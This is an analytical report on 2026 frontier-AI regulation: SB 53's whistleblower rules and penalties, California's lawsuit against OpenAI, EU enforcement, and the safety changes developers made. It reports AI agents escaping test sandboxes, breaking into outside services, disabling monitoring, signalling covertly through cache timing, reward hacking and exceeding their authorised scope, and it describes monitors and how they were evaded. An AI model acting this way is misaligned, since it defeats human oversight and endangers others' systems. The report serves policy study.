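Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in 2025 that SB 53 had no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists and researchers can test a released model, but the state may have to depend on an employee who is willing to speak about an unreleased one.

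LawAI explains that even before SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code barred employers from retaliating against an employee who reported a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company. SB 53 made this protection more useful because ignoring a safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk is now a violation that any employee can report.

The Act mainly adds protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation of law. This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

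| Who makes the report | Reports a violation of SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected under the general labour law | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

If a safety researcher finds that a model used in-house can help design a pathogen, the company can no longer dismiss the researcher for telling the Attorney General, even if it has fully followed its framework. This protection began in 2026 and applies only if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. A colleague in marketing who read the same test results would not be protected.

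It is unclear which employees the definition covers. LawAI thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before reporting.

The Act does not protect contractors. Companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, so some of the people most likely to notice a danger are unprotected. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

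### Where an employee can report, and the right to sue

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not expressly protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI points out that Cal OES is not on the list of recipients for reports of danger, although employees can report violations there under the older law. A covered employee therefore cannot safely report a lawful but dangerous internal use to Cal OES, even though that office receives the internal-use summaries.

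Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report.

If a company opens its anonymous reporting channel only to covered employees, it may be able to work out who wrote a report, and LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly forbid it to try. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. An employee who was sincere but had little evidence could therefore follow the procedure, be identified, and have no claim under this part of the Act.

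LawAI also criticizes the lack of any confidentiality requirement for reports to the state. This criticism seems too strong, because SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

An employee can sue under SB 53 if the company retaliates. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over its other duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate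 reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

This right probably matters more than the official penalty, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford that, but it might fear a lawsuit in which it had to explain its safety decisions.

### The September amendments

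Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, officers and board members. Legislators narrowed this in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) compared the narrowed version with the advice of Newsom's expert group, which had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors and cover any safety hazard.

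Two early supporters were disappointed by the narrower definition. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had the protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the developers' worries about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

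Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors from whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, not leaks to competitors or newspapers, and it exempts employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. The risk of unfair accusations is a better reason, since even a confidential complaint can take up a company's time and lead to legal fees. But SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, so it doesn't protect reports that have no basis.

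SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before any harm occurs, as Senator Wiener told the newspaper. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists, but does not need proof. The critics overstated their case on this point. Winshell wrote that employees have protection only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe, and a table in the article lists SB 53's protection before harm as "Not protected". The Act's list of critical safety incidents, three of which require harm, helps determine who counts as a covered employee, but it does not limit what that employee may report.

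A stronger objection is that the threshold for protection is high. A covered employee who expected a model to cause 40 deaths, and no other serious injuries, would have no protection under the new rule unless the company had also broken a law. LawAI worries that people will be deterred from reporting at all because such numbers are hard to estimate.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Winshell notes that the state's existing labour law protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, that law also covers contractors and can apply to significant harm to a single person. Someone who reports an AI danger in New York may therefore be better protected than under California's provision, which was written for such reports. LawAI also says the EU's whistleblower directive protects family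 members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

### Company policies and use of the protection

Legislators were worried about a practice that William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, had described at a US Senate hearing in September 2024. He said departing staff could lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It does not address companies taking back equity, and it does not make clear whether former employees count as covered employees.

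The Act also requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, gave the Act credit for this rule and for requiring a secure reporting channel, though she criticized it more broadly. These are the clearest changes the law requires in company policy, but outsiders cannot easily check them because they happen inside the company.

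How well the state handles a report will depend on its staff. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. The article also argues that if the state takes reports seriously, companies' own policies could indirectly improve. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, now works at Cal OES.

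Starting 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce annual, anonymized reports on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. These will provide the first official figures on use of the protection, but they will leave out concerns that employees raised only inside their companies. A low number could mean that employees were afraid to go to the state, or that their employers had dealt with the problem first.

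## Enforcement and what a violation costs

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but the caption of his complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalties are very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

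### Who can act, and with what evidence

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement that the Act forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. Competitors, customers and campaign groups can make public allegations, as The Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cannot sue a developer over its framework or its reports. The penalty clause provides only for money and does not mention court orders that would make a company improve its monitoring or hold back a model.

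Some of these violations are much easier to prove than others. Anyone can see that a company has not published a framework. The state needs the test results themselves to show that a summary of them was misleading, and it will usually need internal records of what staff tested and who approved the release to show that a company broke its framework. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to inspect models or logs, so he has to use his ordinary investigative subpoenas. A company can answer a subpoena narrowly, or object and leave the state to ask a court to enforce it.

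The office has also had to build up its expertise. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that it planned to hire "investigative technologists" and an AI expert.

Enforcement in New York will be similar once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. DIGIT's daily charge for a missing disclosure statement would add up to $365,000 over a year. The ban on operating a frontier model in the state without a statement on file is a more serious threat.

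The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model. Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to cooperate with any of these measures, as well as one that breaches its main duties. The Commission can therefore punish a company for withholding evidence without first proving what the evidence would have shown.

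### What the maximum penalties amount to

In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At $40 billion a year, a company takes in about $76,000 a minute, so about 13 minutes of revenue would cover SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
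| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion, if turnover were $40 billion | 11 days |

The European figure is too high for OpenAI in 2026 because it is based on a revenue run rate instead of turnover. A run rate scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. Turnover is what the company sold over a year, and the AI Act uses the preceding financial year. Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $3.3 billion in December. Its run rate in December is about $40 billion, but its turnover for the year is about $26 billion, which would make the maximum fine about $0.8 billion. If the company keeps growing, it will be larger still by the time the Commission fines it.

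The American figures may be too low, because the state can allege more than one violation. Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, omits this from the transparency report, and publicly claims to have followed the framework. The Attorney General could plausibly count three violations and ask for $3 million. SB 53 does not define the unit of violation, so he might also argue that each day of the release was a separate one. Ninety days would then cost up to $90 million, which is still less than one day's revenue for a developer earning $40 billion a year. Matching a European fine of $1.2 billion would take 1,200 violations in California or about 400 in New York.

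A penalty deters a company if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. Suppose a test that the framework requires would delay a new model's launch by a week, and the model would add 1% to the company's annual revenue of $40 billion. The delay would lose the company about $7.7 million in revenue. If it cared only about money, it would skip the test even if it was certain to pay SB 53's maximum for one violation. Faced with a possible $1.2 billion fine, it would run the test if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 0.6%.

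The example exaggerates the gain, since revenue is not profit and some customers would buy a week later instead. But even if the real gain were a tenth as large, California's penalty would deter the company only if it thought its chance of paying was above about three in four. No court appears to have imposed an SB 53 penalty, so companies have little reason to think the chance is that high.

Besides the financial penalty, an investigation takes up the time of lawyers and senior staff, and a court finding that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk could drive away customers. A well-known developer probably fears these consequences more than the $1 million. But they depend on publicity, and the public will hear little about a small breach in a confidential filing.

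Maximum fines are larger relative to revenue for smaller companies. A developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would need about 17 hours to earn $1 million. In Europe, the flat maximum of €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, but this is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

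### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Attorney General's office had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes the Attorney General as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. He has since sued OpenAI but appears not to have sued Anthropic.

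The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 defendants the state may identify later. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, which made the July attack "entirely foreseeable." According to the complaint, OpenAI removes protections from its models while it trains and tests them, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out.

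OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The more serious incidents alleged in the complaint include agents getting into foreign government databases holding health information, and agents obtaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

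#### Safety promises as evidence of deception

The claim closest to SB 53 is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

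The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack cites only the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and the public nuisance statute (Civil Code section 3494), although SB 53 forbids conduct very similar to what the complaint alleges. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53, and neither do the accounts of the suit by IBTimes UK, Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

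SB 53 could still enter the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the "unlawful" part lets the state rely on a violation of another statute. The state could therefore argue that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by violating SB 53. But in its most prominent arguments, the state cites OpenAI's safety promises as evidence of deception, not as a framework the company was bound to follow.

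The state has several possible reasons for choosing the older laws:

- **Remedies.** The Unfair Competition Law allows a court to order changes and to make a company give up money it gained. SB 53's penalty clause offers up to $1 million per violation.
- **Intent.** SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived.
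- **Subject.** A promise that a test environment is secure might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, while the older law covers misleading statements on any subject.
- **The state's earlier position.** Cal OES had already told the legislature that the July attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, which would make a claim for failure to report it awkward.

Bonta's office has not publicly given any of these as its reason, so they remain inferences. The state could amend its complaint to rely on SB 53.

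OpenAI was making assurances about its safeguards long before SB 53 applied, so the state could probably have brought the deception claim without the Act. A company's SB 53 framework gives a future Attorney General more evidence for such a claim, because it is a dated public statement of what the company does, which the company must keep current. This makes the Act more useful than it would seem from its penalties alone, but it also gives lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague.

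According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were not being tested, so the episode seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the July attack was. OpenAI would still owe Cal OES a report only if the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

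#### The nuisance claim and the money at stake

A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. According to an NPR report cited in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the complaint mentions the danger of rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

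OpenAI can argue that its agents have not shut down a power grid or a hospital, and that a court should not treat a risk as harm that has already happened. The state's best response is to point to the actual intrusions, which suggest that the problem will recur. The state's claim does not depend on any promise by OpenAI, so it would also apply to a company that had published nothing about its safety practices. SB 53 has no equivalent, because it does not set a standard for how securely a company must test.

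Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants a court order forcing OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would go further than anything SB 53 requires. The state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

OpenAI earns $2,500, the maximum penalty per violation, in about two seconds. The total penalty could be lower or higher than SB 53 would allow, depending on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers who saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for one defendant.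 A California appeals court accepted a large count in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each communication.

#### The dispute over documents

The complaint also shows how hard it is for the state to get evidence. It alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office is now asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

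If the state's account is right, an office with subpoena powers still could not establish how many incidents there had been, or what happened in them, more than three months after the attack. It would have at least as much trouble checking whether a company had followed its framework when nothing had visibly gone wrong. The suit may help, though, because it lets the state demand documents and question employees under the court's supervision.

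The state may have another way to put pressure on OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that the company signed a binding agreement with Bonta when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That would be a firmer obligation than most in SB 53, but it applies only to OpenAI.

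#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when its agents depart from its instructions or goals. The state claims obstruction, but Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

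Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models, which may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every major developer had identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The other companies' disclosures also don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. A case of this size could take years, and the parties may settle first.

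The suit is also politically difficult for California. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a state that depends on these companies for revenue may hesitate to seek an order stopping one of them from developing its next model.

### The Commission's first steps

The Commission issued its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. In a binding request, the Commission states the legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline, and warns of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. California says OpenAI replied to it with blog posts and redacted messages. If a company replied that way to a binding request, the Commission could begin proceedings over the reply itself.

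The Commission does not appear to have imposed a fine or issued a corrective order by early December. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because it must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's defence before fining it. Four months would be very fast for a first case. The Commission also has to decide disputed questions that nobody has litigated yet, such as what counts as "adequate" security.

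When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. A signatory that broadly kept to the code may therefore pay less for the same breach than a company that refused to sign, such as Meta. This gives companies a financial reason to sign, but signatories can still be fined.

Much of this process is confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator is pressing companies hard or doing very little. A request for information could lead a provider to fix a weak test or improve its security without any public sign that the law was the cause.

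### Audits and other checks before something goes wrong

California sued after an attack that the victim had already made public. An audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's testing earlier, but legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York dropped its own when it amended the RAISE Act. Neither state requires regular outside checks on whether a company follows its framework.

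Illinois will require audits of developers' safety practices under SB 315 from the start of 2027. A developer is unlikely to run separate safety procedures for each state, so an Illinois audit would cover much of the same conduct that California regulates. If the auditor found a breach, California's Attorney General would know what information to request from the developer.

The value of a compliance audit depends on the developer's framework. xAI's December 2025 framework set numerical limits that an auditor could have checked a model against. Under the June 2026 version, an auditor could check that xAI had judged the risk acceptable, but not whether that judgement was right. Requiring audits against each company's own framework could therefore reward the companies that promised least.

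Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, since the company they examine usually pays them. Two California bills address this problem. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence. Neither bill, as introduced, required frontier developers to commission an audit, but both would have made audits more trustworthy where another law or a customer demanded one.

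Governor Newsom addressed independent checks in a September 2026 order. The recommendations he released on 18 November would extend outside testing and verification to training as well as deployment. If California adopted them, an outsider could examine a model at the stage when OpenAI's agents escaped. Until the state makes them binding, SB 53 lets developers decide how much outside checking to have, as long as they describe it truthfully.

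### Federal attempts to override state laws

A company deciding how much to spend on compliance with a state law also has to consider whether the law will last. Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That autumn, supporters of pre-emption tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. In a letter announced in California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general opposed the provision, arguing that states needed to be able both to use their existing laws against AI risks and to write new ones. Congress passed the bill without it.

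On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order. But the order gave developers some reason to think a federal challenge might spare them a penalty.

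In November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress, according to Barmann. A federal law that replaced the state laws with inspections and turnover-based fines would deter companies more than SB 53 does, while one that only overrode the state laws would leave the European rules as the main legal constraint on frontier developers.

The threat of pre-emption probably weakens SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than Bonta's suit, because those two laws regulate AI developers specifically and are the obvious targets. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business. Congress might well leave them alone even if it overrode state laws on AI. A developer that expects SB 53 to disappear would still have to answer for misleading the public about its safeguards.

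## Changes in testing, security and release during 2026, and what prompted them

No regulator appears to have penalised a frontier developer under any of the three laws by early December 2026, but developers changed how they trained, tested and released models during the year, sometimes at considerable cost. OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, and both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. If the laws helped bring about these changes, the Stanford critics of SB 53 were too harsh in arguing that it only made companies disclose their intentions.

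### The main changes

The RAISE Act's duties did not apply in 2026, so the last column covers only SB 53 and the EU rules.

| When | Change | Reason the company gave | Did SB 53 or the EU rules require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Stronger models and heavier internal use of AI agents | Article 55 requires adequate security, but not this measure |
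| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month | Flawed environments that rewarded cheating | No specific duty |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities | EU code, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
| July–August | Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by its models during tests | Evaluations: no. Training: EU code, if Anthropic judged the risk unacceptable |
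| September | OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyber functions | Critical cyber capability | Arguably both, because OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at unacceptable risk |
| Disclosed in September | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unknown |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses frontier training again | A model got out of its offline training environment | EU code, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
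| From September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards | Arguably both, because of the same promise on deployment |
| September–November | Anthropic and OpenAI arrange for evaluators to work inside the company | Anthropic's pledge; the White House accord | No; SB 53 requires only a statement of how far outsiders took part |

The EU code comes closest to requiring the training pauses, because signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such condition. OpenAI has not said that it found the risks unacceptable in July or September.

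### OpenAI's training pauses

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, the models had broken into four services that OpenAI did not name.

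The pause gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, it generates. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

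OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that wanted only to satisfy SB 53 would have had little reason to use that much. Three days after announcing the monitoring, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training, so it did not treat SB 53 as already requiring this.

The second pause followed another escape. OpenAI had by then replaced live internet access in frontier training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. On 20 September a model got out through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

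During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did escape from virtual machines, the software barriers between a model's workspace and the underlying computer, and they found a way to signal to each other by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI had kept a few connections to logging and authentication services, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every one of those services.

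OpenAI has since made such attacks part of how it decides whether training can go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind nuclear operators make, though OpenAI called that standard "aspirational".

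Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research tested its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

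The timing strongly suggests that the incidents prompted both pauses. OpenAI began the first immediately after the July attack and the second after the September escape. In its August account, it gave the attack and Astra's capabilities as its reasons for the first pause and didn't mention any law.

### Limits on Astra and its successor

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company would at first offer the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and would give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

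OpenAI also strengthened the general version. In one set of requests for prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Both results are OpenAI's own, and the second comes from a simulation.

OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A customer using Astra through the programming interface would simply see the task stop.

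SB 53 is a more plausible influence on Astra's release than on the training pauses, because it makes OpenAI's promise on deployment binding. OpenAI had found that Astra could attack well-defended systems without human help, so releasing it without adequate safeguards would have risked a violation. The law left OpenAI to decide which safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI had acted similarly before SB 53 existed, though. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans to add safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. No frontier AI law applied to it then. The limits on Astra follow the same pattern, so OpenAI might well have imposed them without SB 53.

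The executive branch may also influence release decisions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra. Earlier in the year, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more users access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A developer that depends on the federal government's goodwill may restrict a model to keep that goodwill, regardless of what California's law requires.

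The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Because Astra is unreleased, SB 53 has not required OpenAI to disclose publicly which standard the model failed to meet.

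### Anthropic's changes before and after July

Anthropic transferred 150 engineers as part of a security campaign that began in early April, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of the company's response to its models' break-ins, but Anthropic did not discover those until July.

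The campaign took priority over other work, including research. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from model training to security and safeguards. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

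Anthropic gave two main reasons for the campaign: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using so many autonomous agents that its older methods of controlling access no longer worked. This explanation fits the scale of the effort better than a legal one, because a company preparing to show "adequate" security would not obviously need to stop most product development. The timing does fit a legal explanation, since most teams finished shortly before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55's security duty.

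Anthropic had also interrupted training before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

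These earlier interruptions make it less likely that Anthropic needed a law to pause again in the summer. After finding the break-ins, it stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, during which it built a classifier that blocks a model's escape attempts before they run.

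Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who receive models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
- check that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways around it;
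- state in the prompt which systems the model may touch;
- monitor the test in real time and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

OpenAI also tightened the conditions for outside cyber testing in August, after incidents at the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular.

None of the three laws required Anthropic to stop these evaluations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their most capable models, so a long halt might have caused a legal problem. Anthropic resumed outside testing by the end of August. It did not name any statute in its account of these changes.

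Meta said much less about its own delay. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg cited the company's postponement of a Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. They would have access comparable to an employee's and could follow a model's training instead of testing only the finished product. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

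In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, METR had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted internal documents and interviews with key employees. The new arrangements go further and differ between the two companies.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

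OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect them. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

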